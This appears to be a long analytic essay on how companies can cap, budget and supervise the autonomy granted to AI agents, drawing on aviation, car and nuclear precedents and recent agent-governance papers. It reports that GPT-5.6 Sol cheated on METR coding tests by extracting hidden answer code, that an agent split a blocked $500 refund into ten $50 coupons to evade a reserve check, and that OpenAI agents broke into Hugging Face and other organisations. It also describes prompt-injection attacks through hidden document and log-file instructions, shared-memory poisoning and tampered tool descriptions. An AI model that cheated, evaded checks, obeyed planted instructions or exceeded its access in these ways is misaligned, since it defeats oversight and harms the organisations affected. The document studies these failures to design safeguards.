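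For p = 1% and r = 0.1%, the ceiling is ten grants, which a company making the maximum of five a quarter reaches in six months. After that, it can make a new grant only by withdrawing an old one, so the ceiling's usefulness depends on how well the company can withdraw permissions it has come to rely on.

A rate cap is enough on its own if grants become safer with age. Suppose the risk of each grant halves every quarter because the operators find and fix its faults. The five newest grants then contribute 0.5%, the five before them 0.25%, the five before those 0.125%, and so on. The total never rises above about 1%, however many grants accumulate. The rate of new grants therefore determines the risk, and halving the cap halves it.

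Changes cause about 70% of outages in web services, according to Google's figures. Some of an agent's risks probably also come mostly from recent changes, such as a new permission. An agent that misreads a rare type of invoice will do so early on, and somebody will correct its instructions. But other risks do not depend on how new the permission is. Telukunta and colleagues describe an attack in which a document with hidden instructions reaches a purchasing agent. The agent then writes false entries into a memory that other agents share and calls a tool whose reply the attacker has also prepared. An attacker can try this at any time, and may prefer to wait until the agent has wider access and people have stopped checking. Severe incidents seem more likely than ordinary errors to come from such causes. A company that worries mainly about severe incidents therefore needs a ceiling on total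 autonomy as well as a cap on new autonomy in each period.

### How much people can supervise

The other main argument for a cap is that the people who supervise the agents have limited capacity. Under the CASE inequality, V_human × G ≥ V_agents, the supervisors' capacity multiplied by the gain from their tools must at least match the variety of the agents' behaviour. Telukunta and colleagues add two conditions that make this close to a limit on new grants of autonomy. The inequality must hold at the busiest moment, not just on average, and an organisation should treat any shortfall as a hard deployment blocker. A shortfall would therefore block deployment even if the agents had a clean error record.

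The difference between peak and average can be large. Suppose a company's supervisors can investigate 60 cases a day, and each grant produces one case on an average day and three on its worst. The company can supervise 60 grants on an average day, but only 20 if the worst days coincide, as they might when a shared system fails. A tool that resolves half of the cases without a supervisor would raise the limit from 20 to 40. The cap here comes from a staffing calculation, and the company can raise it by spending money on supervision.

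Agents also affect one another, so the work of supervising them grows faster than their number. Telukunta and colleagues write the risk of n interacting agents as

R_swarm = Σ R_i + Σ φ(i, j) + higher-order terms

where R_i is the risk of agent i alone and φ(i, j) is the extra risk from agents i and j sharing memory, tools or messages. Tests of single agents measure only the first sum. The second has a term for each pair of agents that interact. Five agents can form 10 pairs and 40 agents can form 780, so eight times as many agents produce 78 times as many pairs.

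Suppose, in the earlier example, that each grant goes to a separate agent and each pair of agents adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of an incident per quarter. With 40 agents, the quarterly chance of an incident rises only from 3.9% to 4.7%, but with 200 agents it rises from 18% to 33%. These numbers are invented, and most pairs of agents in a real company would not interact. Still, the risk from interactions could be too small to notice in a pilot and make up nearly half the total in a large fleet.

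Telukunta and colleagues describe an invented scenario that shows how such a failure could escape an error budget. An agent that sorts IT incidents mistakes a harmless login anomaly for a stolen password and records its conclusion in a shared store. Other agents read the record, lock accounts and quarantine devices. Supervisors receive thousands of alerts, each plausible by itself, while the monitoring screens show every agent as healthy. The scenario combines kinds of failure that they document separately. Interactions between agents played some part in 27% of the 62 real incidents they collected.

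The paper also describes what it calls the zero-touch deployment paradox, in which the better a company becomes at deploying agents automatically, the sooner it has more of them than its supervisors can oversee. Telukunta and colleagues say this happened on platforms they have worked on. Once automation had removed the delay in releasing agents, growth was limited by how fast the company could build up its oversight.

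They want a company to pay for better oversight in the same planning cycle as automation, and they do not conclude that it should cap deployment. A defender of the cap can accept this and still point out that some companies won't spend the money, and others won't have spent it yet. If G stays the same, a company can satisfy the inequality only by holding down V_agents. The paper's maturity model also puts oversight first. A company must meet the oversight condition for every team of people and agents before it reaches the third of the model's four levels above the starting point. It doesn't have to let error budgets set autonomy across the fleet until it moves to the fourth.

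The same argument counts against a cap that never changes. The first five agents create 10 pairs, but adding five more to a fleet of 40 creates 210. A limit of five new agents a quarter that suited the first year might be far too generous in the third. If supervision is the reason for the cap, the company should reset it each quarter based on its supervisors' remaining capacity, even if it can only estimate that roughly.

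### Limits on aircraft, cars and reactors

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of a Boeing 737-9 MAX on Alaska Airlines Flight 1282. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded 171 of these aircraft. Nineteen days after the accident, the FAA (2024) told Boeing that it would not approve any production increase or additional production lines for the 737 MAX until it was satisfied that Boeing had resolved its quality problems. The announcement gave no monthly figure, but in practice the limit was 38 aircraft a month. HeraldNet's *Facing skeptical Senate committee, FAA chief defends Boeing oversight* reports that Mike Whitaker, then head of the FAA, later told a Senate subcommittee that Boeing would have to meet key safety metrics before the cap was lifted.

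The FAA kept the limit at 38 planes a month for 21 months. A six-week audit found failures in how Boeing controlled its manufacturing processes and handled and stored parts, and Boeing submitted a plan to correct them. The timeline in FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024) describes weekly meetings between senior officials and the company to review its performance figures, and monthly checks on its progress. For much of this time, Boeing built fewer planes than the limit allowed. It reached 38 a month only in the second quarter of 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FAA allows Boeing to increase 737 Max production* (2025).

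In October 2025, after inspectors had reviewed the production lines, the FAA raised the limit to 42 a month, according to Yamat and Funk (2025). In May 2026 it supported a rise to 47, after another review and after Boeing had tested its system at that rate. AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing’s Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says* describes the cap as lifted in October 2025, while The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production* describes output as still capped at 42 the following May. Either way, the FAA reviewed the factories before each increase. The limit no longer holds Boeing back. At the end of October 2026 the company was still trying to stabilise production at 47 a month, and it planned to reach 52 in the second half of 2027, according to CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027* (2026).

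The FAA also issued the airworthiness certificate for every new 737 MAX itself until September 2025, when it again let Boeing perform final safety inspections. It checked each aircraft and still limited how many Boeing could build, because a factory that hurries may make mistakes that an inspection of the finished aircraft misses. A company that hurries its own approvals could miss mistakes too. A committee that considers five grants of autonomy a quarter can examine the records of each, but one that considers 50 will probably read summaries.

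AviationPros reports that Boeing once hoped to build 57 planes a month at its plant in Renton, near Seattle. Its chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, now says this is impossible "with our current safety and quality processes", so the company has opened another line elsewhere. Boeing is adding capacity to raise output, much as a company that wants more agents would have to under the CASE inequality.

The Boeing case is an imperfect precedent for a pure grant cap, though. The FAA imposed its limit after an accident and eased it when the company's performance improved, so the limit depended on Boeing's record throughout. It also restricted only how many aircraft Boeing could add each month, not how many could be in service.

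US car law is a closer match. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can exempt vehicles from federal safety standards, for example to let a manufacturer try out a new safety feature. A manufacturer with this kind of exemption may sell no more than 2,500 exempted vehicles in any 12-month period. When NHTSA exempted a small driverless delivery vehicle made by Nuro in 2020, it allowed 5,000 over two years, the legal maximum.

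Congress wrote the 2,500-vehicle limit into the statute, so NHTSA cannot raise it even for a manufacturer with an excellent record. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have raised the limit for automated vehicles in stages to 100,000 a year, but the Senate did not pass it. In 2025 NHTSA promised to decide on applications faster, but the limit did not change. A limit that only a legislature can change is hard for a manufacturer to negotiate away, but it may also long outlast the reasons for choosing it.

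Like a quarterly grant cap, the vehicle limit does not restrict how much accumulates over time. It restricts each manufacturer's annual sales, so ten manufacturers could together put 25,000 exempted vehicles on the road every year, and the total would keep growing until the older vehicles wore out.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) deals with accumulation more directly. When the operator of a US reactor wants to change the terms of its licence, it can support the request with an estimate of how much the change would raise the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. The commission's Regulatory Guide 1.174, in its 2018 revision, sets out how it treats these estimates:

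| Increase in the yearly chance of core damage | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Considers it, normally without requiring a figure for the plant's total risk |
| Between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100,000 | Considers it if the operator can reasonably show that the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider it |

For changes in the middle band, permission depends on the plant's total risk as well as on the change itself, as it would under a ceiling. In the lowest band, small increases can still add up, since 100 changes, each adding just below 1 in 1,000,000, would together add nearly 1 in 10,000. The NRC therefore tells operators to consider each request in the light of earlier ones and encourages them to track how past changes have affected the plant's risk. The guide lets operators make any number of changes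 in a year, provided that the combined risk stays low.

### What to count

A count works for aircraft and cars because one 737 MAX is much like another. Grants of autonomy vary far more, from read access to a calendar to authority to make payments.

A plain count also encourages people to ask for more at once. If the support team can have only one of the quarter's five grants, it will request permission to "manage customer accounts", which covers refunds of any size, cancellations and changes of address, rather than permission to issue refunds under $50. The company stays within its cap but takes on more risk than it would have with ten narrow grants. A threshold for each change, like the NRC's, instead encourages people to divide one large change into several small ones that each fall below the threshold.

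A company could limit both by assigning each grant points according to the harm it could do, and capping the total. Read access might count as one point, small refunds as five and payments to new accounts as 50. There would then be no advantage in splitting or combining requests, as long as the points were roughly right. This is close to what the NRC does, but companies have no models of their agents like the detailed plant models, built up over decades, that reactor operators use to calculate the chance of core damage.

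In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) propose a way to estimate an AI system's total risk while it runs. They define risk as expected harm, the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability and summed over all outcomes. They divide the risk among three sources (the data, the hardware and the model) and give each a budget. The system's total risk, R, must not exceed the sum of the three budgets, B. If the estimated risk from one source gets too high, the monitoring software restricts the system, for example by requiring a person to approve its high-risk decisions.

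Nobody can observe these risks directly, so the software infers them from the system's inputs and outputs, using a statistical model that starts with prior beliefs about each source. Banerjee and Raju prove that, with at least a chosen probability, all three risks will stay within their budgets over a chosen period. The proof assumes that the software's estimates of the chance of a breach are accurate to within a known error, and that it always has a strong enough restriction available. Banerjee and Raju say that operators would have to establish these conditions for each deployment.

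One part of their method addresses the problem of small approvals. It starts with the total chance of a breach that the operator will accept and divides that among the sources and the time steps. With three sources, an operator that accepts a 5% chance of any breach over eight quarters has 24 shares, so each source gets about 0.2% per quarter. Spreading the same total over a longer period makes each share smaller. If the operator instead approves grants one at a time, the total is whatever the approvals add up to.

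However, CENTRY budgets for a single AI system rather than a company's whole set of permissions. Its sum also leaves out some interaction risk, so the guarantee for the whole system is that R stays below B plus an error term. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that this term may be too large to ignore in complex systems. They suggest adding terms for interactions among several AI systems, which are equivalent to φ(i, j) in the CASE paper.

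To use the calculation in this section, a company would also need to know the risk of each grant, which the example assumed to be 1 in 1,000 per quarter. To be 95% confident from experience alone that the average risk is no higher than that, the company would need about 3,000 incident-free quarters, counted across all its grants. With 40 grants in force, that would take nearly 19 years, so in practice somebody would have to set the points by judgement.

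## The case for judging each grant, with no budget per period

An error budget limits the number of bad decisions in a period, and a grant cap limits the number of new permissions. Several published schemes for giving agents more autonomy have no such limit. Their designers ask whether one agent has shown that it can do one kind of task, regardless of what else the company has approved that quarter. Google's reliability engineers have also concluded that error budgets are the wrong tool for some losses, such as a leak of private data, because the only acceptable number is zero. None of these writers sets out to refute period budgets, and Google still uses them for ordinary outages, but their work can be used to argue for doing without one.

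### Earning one permission at a time

When one budget covers all of an agent's work, a good record on easy decisions can make up for mistakes on harder ones. The billing agent in the earlier example makes two bad decisions in 1,000 on an ordinary day. That meets its target of 99.5% good decisions, so the company may give it new permissions. But only 300 of the 1,000 decisions are refunds or subscription changes. If both mistakes are among those, the agent gets one in 150 wrong and misses the target on the decisions that move customers' money.

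Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, avoid this by giving each skill its own level of autonomy. At first the agent only watches a professional work. Once a person authorises it, the agent writes practice drafts, and a supervisor reviews all of them. At the next level it prepares real outputs, and a person approves each one before it takes effect. The agent acts alone only at the top level, where people step in for exceptions.

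To move up from the practice level or the approval level, the agent has to pass a test. The company divides its outputs for that skill into separate windows of N consecutive outputs and calculates a correction rate for each window W:

ρ(W) = (outputs in W that a person had to correct) ÷ N

Promotion then has four conditions:

1. The rate in the latest window is lower than it was three windows earlier.
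2. The rate in the latest window is no higher than a ceiling that the company has set.
3. If the company has a validated automatic scorer, a set share of the latest outputs reaches an acceptable score.
4. A person authorises the promotion, and the system records it.

Suppose the billing agent drafts refunds for approval, and the company measures the correction rate over windows of 500 drafts, with a ceiling of 3%. Employees correct 30 drafts in the first window, then 24, 19 and 13 in the next three. The fourth window's rate is 2.6%, below both the ceiling and the first window's 6%, so a manager may let the agent issue refunds alone. The decision doesn't depend on the agent's record on subscription changes or on how many other agents were promoted that month.

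The software moves a skill back down without anyone's permission when the correction rate passes a separate limit, or when requests seem too different from those the agent has handled before. Before the skill can move back up, the agent must pass the whole test again and a person must sign off again.

Read literally, the first condition bars a faultless agent from promotion, because if reviewers corrected nothing three windows ago, the agent cannot improve on that. An agent that isn't improving will still meet the condition nearly half the time, because correction rates rise and fall by chance. Promotion therefore depends mostly on the ceiling.

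Weber and Taneja themselves point to a more serious weakness. A low correction rate may mean that the agent is good, or that its reviewers have stopped reading. They recommend periodic seeded checks, in which the company plants known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. If reviewers catch only 12 of 20 planted errors, the true rate behind a measured 2.6% is probably about 4.3%, and the agent in the example should have stayed at its existing level of autonomy. This estimate assumes that the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

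The promotion rule remains untested. In a pilot, Weber and Taneja gave 40 to 60 prompts to one language model and had another grade the answers on six qualities. When the topics shifted, the average grade fell from 0.957 to 0.930, and changing technique at runtime restored it. This shows that software can detect and respond to a drop in graded quality. They did not track any skill up or down the levels.

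### Slow promotion and fast demotion

*HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI tools, relies more on elapsed time. At Tier 1, an AI tool helps a person who does the work. At Tier 2, the tool produces the work and a person reviews all of it before delivery. At Tier 3, the work goes out and people check a sample afterwards, starting at 20%. At Tier 4, the tool works independently within set bounds, and people handle exceptions and run audits.

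A tool must spend at least three work cycles at Tier 1, five at Tier 2 and eight at Tier 3 before moving up. With the two-week cycles in Bara's worked example, it would need at least 32 weeks to reach Tier 4. During these cycles, its error rate must stay below the tier's threshold, and it must make no critical errors. The team must also confirm that it has the people and procedures for the next tier's checks.

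An agent is demoted immediately if it makes a critical error, if its error rate stays above the threshold for two cycles running, or if there are too few people to check its work. Any team member can trigger a demotion without formal approval. Bara deliberately made demotion easier than promotion, to counteract the pressure that teams feel to delegate too early. In the billing agent's bad week, the CASE rule left the agent issuing refunds until Wednesday evening, whereas under Bara's rule an employee who noticed the wrong refunds on Monday could have put it back under review that day.

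Bara also limits how much autonomy some tasks can ever get. He rates each task by how well defined it is, how easily a person can check the result, how much harm an error would do and how good the AI's record is. A task with the best ratings on the other three can go to Tier 4 if an error would do little harm. If an error would have serious legal, financial or safety consequences, it can go no higher than Tier 2, where a person still reviews every output. An agent that makes large payments would therefore stay under review however good its record.

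Bara estimated the cycle counts and has not yet tested the framework in the field. He lists error budgets as a source for the tiers' thresholds, so he isn't opposed to them.

Google, which does run agents in production, puts more weight on tests against past incidents. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe how the company builds the record of success an agent needs before it can act alone at L3. Every night, software tests the agents on a changing set of recent incidents. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the right repair exactly, down to the program and version, so a vague suggestion to roll something back scores nothing. When an engineer marks an incident as resolved, the system suggests a record of what fixed it, which the engineer accepts, changes or rejects. The engineers' responses become the reference data. Google also uses software to label incidents, but it calibrates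 those labels against ones that experts have verified, because wrong labels would make the agents' scores unreliable.

Even after an agent is promoted to L3, Google's control software checks each repair before the agent carries it out. The software tests the change without applying it, confirms that the repair addresses an open incident and looks for conflicting changes in progress. It can downgrade the request to L2, but the downgrade applies only to that request, and the agent may act alone on the next. Under the CASE rule, by contrast, the billing agent needed 19 working days of supervision to regain its autonomy after a bad week.

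The red button withdraws L3 permissions and lets engineers pause every agent action in progress and block new ones. It directly controls all the grants in force, but an engineer has to press it, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues intend it for catastrophic outages, when much has already gone wrong. They report that two tools that help engineers diagnose incidents cut repair times by 10% and about 44%, but they give no comparable figure for repairs that agents made alone.

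In these schemes, evidence becomes scarcer once an agent starts acting alone. Weber and Taneja's correction rate depends on people making corrections, and at the top level people rarely look. Bara's 20% sample would miss four out of five isolated errors. In his worked example, an invented software team's sample misses a faulty test, which the team finds only when it combines the code with everything else. Google has an advantage because its control software can check whether a repair worked and the alert cleared, whereas a refund sent to the wrong customer may not produce an alert.

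### Limits within a task

A promotion rule determines whether an agent may restart a service, but not how many times. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who hides an instruction in a log file to make an agent restart the same service repeatedly. Each restart is legitimate because the agent has permission, but together the restarts keep the service down.

The RATION software keeps running totals for each task. Some limits come from the user's request, such as an approved email recipient, a maximum of $200 per transfer or a maximum of three emails. The software blocks any action that breaks one of these. It also learns limits from past attack-free runs of similar tasks. For these, it counts the agent's tool calls, the calls that change data or contact a third party, and the tokens (units of text) the model processes, and sets each limit at the 95th percentile.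 About one ordinary run in 20 would therefore exceed any given learned limit.

Because of these false alarms, the learned limits are soft. When an agent reaches one, the software holds the action, asks the agent to reconsider, and raises the limit by half. A limit of 20 calls becomes 30, then 45, and after four interventions it is about 100. An agent that persists will be allowed to proceed, unless the company adapts the system to ask the user for confirmation, an option Du and colleagues suggest.

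Even so, the totals helped in tests. On the hardest of four security benchmarks, RATION cut the share of successful attacks from 38.7% to 16.5%, while the agent completed slightly more of its users' tasks. On the other three, no more than 1.4% of attacks succeeded. For one of these, AgentDyn, the researchers added the controls one at a time:

| Controls in use | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 53.7% |
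| User's rules on single actions | 22.4% |
| Plus user's limits on totals | 9.1% |
| Plus a list of permitted tools | 5.9% |
| Plus learned limits on totals | 1.4% |

The learned limits made no difference to attacks in the telecom part of the hardest benchmark, so their value varies with the kind of task. When attackers knew how RATION worked and adapted to it, the best attack method succeeded 15.7% of the time, mainly by tampering with the descriptions of the agent's tools. Restoring the trusted descriptions reduced that to 1.2%.

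Each total covers a single task, so an agent that handles 300 refund requests a day gets 300 fresh allowances.

### A price for every action

Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, borrows from insurance instead. Before an agent takes any action with an outside effect, software conservatively estimates how much more the action could lose than a fixed safe alternative, such as drafting a refund for a person to sign. The software subtracts that amount from a reserve. If the reserve is too small, the agent takes the safe alternative or a person takes over.

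The software doesn't refund the price of an action that turns out to be harmless. An error budget shrinks only when something goes wrong, but Chen's reserve shrinks whenever the agent uses significant authority. The reserve therefore doesn't depend on anyone noticing a mistake, but it does depend on the prices being right. Chen's safety guarantee assumes that each price covers the real loss with a known probability.

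What Chen calls the authority frontier is the curve that shows how much of the authority an agent asks for gets through at each size of reserve. In a simulated refund service with five invented cases, it looked like this:

| Reserve | Authority released | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | $13 |
| 200 | 40% | $42 |
| 400 | 63% | $52 |
| 700 | 77% | $147 |
| 1,000 | 100% | $302 |

A manager can see from the curve how much extra autonomy adds to the loss. Going from 400 to 1,000 releases the last 37% of the authority and multiplies the loss nearly sixfold. The change was more abrupt in a database test, where raising the reserve from 6,250 to 6,500 increased the share of runs in which agents deleted a table from zero to 53% and the average loss from $227 to $947.

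Releasing half of the authority required a reserve of 289 in the refund service and 6,457 in the database, a 22-fold difference. A company would need to calibrate a reserve for each kind of work, because it could not infer the right reserve for databases from the one that suits refunds.

Chen also ran three language models live under the same rules, on two database tasks with five runs each. The low reserve prevented all the measured loss in every run. With the high reserve, which was large enough to allow deleting a table, two of the models deleted it in all five runs and the third in only two. This was a small pilot, but it supports judging each grant separately. The risk of the same permission depended on which model held it, so a company that changes models should not assume that its old approvals are still appropriate.

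### Ten coupons and one refund

Chen's own stress tests show what separate judgements can miss. An agent with a reserve of 500 tried to issue a $500 refund. The software counted the refund as 675 against the reserve and blocked it. The agent then issued ten $50 coupons. Each was small enough to be classed as harmless and counted as zero, so all ten went through and the customer received the same $500.

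To close the gap, Chen had the software add up everything that a merchant pays the same customer within a rolling window and price the total E:

price = 1.5 × (E − 50), or zero if E is below 50

Ten coupons now need a reserve of 1.5 × 450, or 675, the same as the refund. The software also calculates the reserve needed for the whole bundle before it releases any part, since otherwise the first few coupons would get through before the reserve ran out. By the same formula, a $40,000 payment to a fraudster, which used one unit of the billing agent's error budget, would need a reserve of 59,925.

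So a scheme that began by scoring single actions needed a total over a period to work. The objection applies to permissions as well, since 40 grants that each carry a 1 in 1,000 risk of a serious incident per quarter together carry a risk of nearly 4%. A manager who applies Weber and Taneja's test to one skill will not see that combined risk. Bara's long qualifying periods don't reveal it either, because they apply to each kind of task separately. Forty kinds of task can complete their eight cycles at the same time and all reach Tier 4 in the same fortnight.

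Bara could answer that a team must have enough people to check the work before it promotes anything, but that condition becomes easier to meet as the team grants more autonomy, because promotion reduces the checking. He estimates that reviewing everything at Tier 2 takes 30% to 60% of the effort on a task, whereas at Tier 3 the team reviews only a sample.

Google's agents cannot change production directly and must go through control software that applies the same limits to agents and people. Before an agent can drain a cell, which means moving traffic away from a group of machines, the software checks that there is enough spare capacity elsewhere and enforces a company-wide rate limit. Giving a fortieth agent permission to drain cells therefore doesn't increase the number of cells that agents can drain at once. The limit works because all these actions pass through one point and use up the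 same resource. Such a limit would not add together the harm from a leaked document in one department and a wrong payment in another.

A quarterly cap can also make an agent with strong evidence wait while a weaker candidate goes ahead because its manager applied first, even though the time of year has no bearing on whether an agent can do the job. That is a good argument against using a quarterly number as the only test, but the total still matters. A ceiling on grants in force, or a shared limit like Google's, would control the total without a quarterly allowance.

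### Losses with no allowance

Treynor Sloss's one exception to the rule that 100% is the wrong target was a pacemaker, but by December 2024 there were more. In *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024) write that error budgets worked well while most of Google's products were stateless web services, which keep no data between requests. They write that Google's products now also have losses that must never occur, with "error budgets of zero", such as privacy breaches, data loss and failures to comply with regulations. Making these failures rare and fixing them quickly isn't enough.

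One main argument for a different method is that reliability engineers usually learn from past failures by looking for patterns across many incidents, but Google works hard to prevent the failures that would supply the data.

The other reason is that a team can meet every SLO without discovering a flaw in the system's design. An SLO normally describes one component, and engineers check whether that component behaves as its designers intended. In a complex system, every component can behave as intended and the whole can still end up in a dangerous state, because the designers left out a requirement or got one wrong.

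Google's engineers therefore turned to Leveson's STAMP, which treats an accident as a failure of control. A controller, human or automated, needs a goal, a way to act on the system, a model of how it works and a way to observe its state. Google uses two techniques built on this idea, STPA to look for future hazards and CAST to examine past accidents.

The central concept is the hazard state, a condition of the whole system that will lead to a loss if the surrounding circumstances are bad enough. An error budget records only losses, but a system can remain in a hazard state for a long time before a loss occurs, which gives engineers time to get it out.

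### A quota cut that nobody saw coming

Falzone and Treynor Sloss illustrate this with a 2021 incident. Google gives its internal services quotas of computing resources. A program called the rightsizer monitors usage and reduces the quota of any service that consistently uses less than its share. The rightsizer was ordinary automation, but it had a grant of autonomy because it cut quotas without prior approval.

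In 2021 Google's quota software received wrong figures for a critical service and calculated a new quota far below the service's actual usage. As a safeguard against such errors, the software held each reduction for several weeks so that somebody could intervene, but it never sent an alert that a reduction was pending. After those weeks the cut took effect, and a significant outage followed.

The pending cut had caused no failures in all those weeks, so a company that tied the rightsizer's autonomy to an error budget would have had nothing to count against the budget. Under the CASE rule, the company might have taken the clean record as a reason to extend the program's powers. Yet the hazard was detectable from the first day, because the proposed quota was already lower than the service's actual use.

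STPA gives engineers a routine for finding such hazards. For each action that a controller can take, they consider four ways in which it could be unsafe. For a billing agent, these might be:

- It fails to act when it should, for example by not blocking a payment from a stolen card.
- It takes the wrong action, such as a refund to the wrong account.
- It acts at the wrong time or in the wrong order, such as refunding a payment before the bank has confirmed it.
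- It stops too soon or goes on too long, for example by repeating a transfer that has already gone through.

They then ask how each could happen. The controller may behave wrongly, or it may get false information or none. Its command may never arrive, or the system that receives it may misbehave. At Google, engineers had paid close attention to how the rightsizer adjusted quotas and much less to the figures it used. The improvements they identified were mostly in other parts of the infrastructure, some of which had seemed unrelated, and none was a new SLO for the rightsizer.

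The billing agent's bad week fits the pattern. Before the first wrong refund, an analyst working through the questions would have asked how the agent learns of a change in the refund rules, and found that it had no way to find out.

### Checking a "never"

Calling a loss unacceptable doesn't prevent it, and somebody still has to find out whether the design works. A year without a privacy breach is weak evidence that it does, for the same reason that a quarter without incidents is.

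Falzone and Treynor Sloss offer some evidence from Google, which has applied STPA to some of its most complex systems and found hundreds of dangerous scenarios that engineers could deal with before they caused an outage. That is a good return for some engineer-weeks per analysis, if the scenarios were realistic. But the article doesn't compare outages or breaches before and after, and nobody can say how many of the scenarios would ever have happened. It also explains the rightsizer analysis with the outcome already known, which makes the faulty figures easier to pick out. On its web page about the method, which lists talks from 2025, Google is more cautious than the article and says it is "exploring" STAMP.

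Their best reply is that hazard states can be measured even when the losses are too rare to count. Google could record how long each pending quota cut goes without its owner knowing and require that no cut stay unannounced for more than a day, with a small number of exceptions allowed each quarter. That would be an SLO with an error budget, applied to a warning sign instead of a loss. Google could therefore allow no losses and still have a budget for the conditions that precede them, although such a budget covers only hazards somebody has already thought of.

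Language models make that limitation worse. Engineers can read the rightsizer's algorithm and work out what it will do with a false figure, but they can't list every way a model might misread a customer's email. The safeguard therefore has to sit outside the model, as Google's control software does, so that it can stop an action whatever the reason behind it.

The analysis also takes time. If each grant needed three engineer-weeks, 40 grants would need 120 engineer-weeks, or more than two years of one person's work, and some of it would need repeating whenever the company changed models. A company that refused to shorten the analysis would grant autonomy slowly even without a cap. A company in a hurry would be tempted to reuse its last analysis for a new agent with little change.

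## Whether AI failures can be counted like downtime

Most of the schemes described so far rely on someone counting an agent's mistakes. The main reason to want a grant cap is fear that the count will miss some. Whether that fear is justified depends on how closely an agent's bad decision resembles a failed web request.

Failed requests are unusually easy to count. Engineers decide beforehand what a failure is, such as a request that returns an error or takes longer than a second, and monitoring software detects failures almost immediately. A busy service handles so many requests that even a tiny failure rate produces plenty of failures to count. The record comes from software rather than from people with a stake in the result, which is why Google calls its monitoring system "a neutral third party".

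Some of an agent's mistakes can be counted almost like downtime. If a billing agent refunds $80 on an $8 order, anyone who compares the two figures can see the error. The other extreme is an agent breaking into another organisation's computers, as OpenAI's agents did at least twice in 2026.

### What counts as a failure

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked at how engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power judge whether a system is reliable. They found four separate qualities and turned them into twelve measures for AI agents.

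| Quality | What the researchers measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether an agent that repeats a task gets the same result, takes the same kinds of action, takes them in the same order and uses similar resources |
| Robustness | How far its success rate falls when tools fail, when data arrives in a different format, and when a user words the request differently |
| Predictability | Whether its stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is more confident when it is right, and a score that reflects both |
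| Safety | How often it breaks set rules, and how serious the breaches are |

An error budget captures little of the first three. Suppose one agent always succeeds on 90% of its tasks and always fails on the rest, while another has a 10% chance of failing any task. Both get 10% of their work wrong, so they use the same amount of budget. But the company can give employees the tasks the first agent always fails, whereas it can't tell which of the second agent's answers to check. The researchers' outcome consistency score averages (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. The first agent scores 1 and the second 0.64.

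Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models did 165 general research tasks and a smaller set of airline customer-service tasks five times each, and then again with reworded instructions, faulty tools and altered data formats. Over that period, the models became much more accurate, but their overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains in customer service and hardly any in research. Newer models were better at judging their own chances of success and broke fewer rules, but they still often solved a task on one attempt and failed it on the next. A company could therefore find that its agents had improved a great deal or barely at all, depending on whether it measured accuracy or reliability.

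A safety score that combines frequency and severity can still rate many minor failures the same as a few serious ones. Rabanser and colleagues give a serious breach a weight of 1, a moderate one 0.5 and a minor one 0.25, then multiply the average weight by the share of tasks that contain a breach. An agent that commits minor breaches in 4% of its tasks gets the same score, 0.99, as one that commits serious breaches in 1%. The researchers keep safety out of their overall average because good results elsewhere could hide a rare disaster.

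A definition of failure written in advance can still be wrong. The customer-service benchmark originally had 50 airline tasks, each with its own correct answer. Other researchers later found errors in 24 of them, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26. Every model's accuracy improved on those. A company with faulty rules would count correct decisions as failures against its agent's budget.

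METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, ran into difficulty even with an established rule. It estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a person. For GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, it used more than 100 coding tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR normally scores an attempt as a failure if the model cheats, meaning that it exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden method. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated such attempts:

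| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR considers none of the three figures robust. It measured ability rather than counting failures, and its result was especially sensitive because excluding the cheating removed all the data for several of the longest tasks. But the same question could arise with a billing agent that pays a correct refund without first checking the customer's identity. If it did this in one decision in 100, it would use 200 units, twice its budget, if the shortcut counted as a failure, and none if only the correctness of the refund mattered.

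Sometimes no rule exists when an AI agent acts, and the developer decides only afterwards what should have been forbidden. In 2026, after finding that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a repository of AI models, OpenAI began searching its logs for other unauthorised activity. The company said that in some cases models "in retrospect, did not have the ideal restrictions applied", according to Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026).

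It is also unclear what should count as one failure. The Straits Times' *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity as user* reports that in mid-September a person briefed on the review put the total at roughly two dozen incidents. Two weeks later, OpenAI said it had notified more than 100 organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general has since sued the company and refers to 80 incidents. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because they come from different dates and measure different things. But an error budget needs a single unit, and a company could count the swarm of agents that broke into Hugging Face together as one failure or as one for each agent.

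### Estimating the total from a sample

A company that has settled on a definition still has to apply it to the billing agent's 20,000 decisions. A server marks every failed request, but a wrong refund looks like any other until somebody compares it with the customer's account, so the company will probably check a sample.

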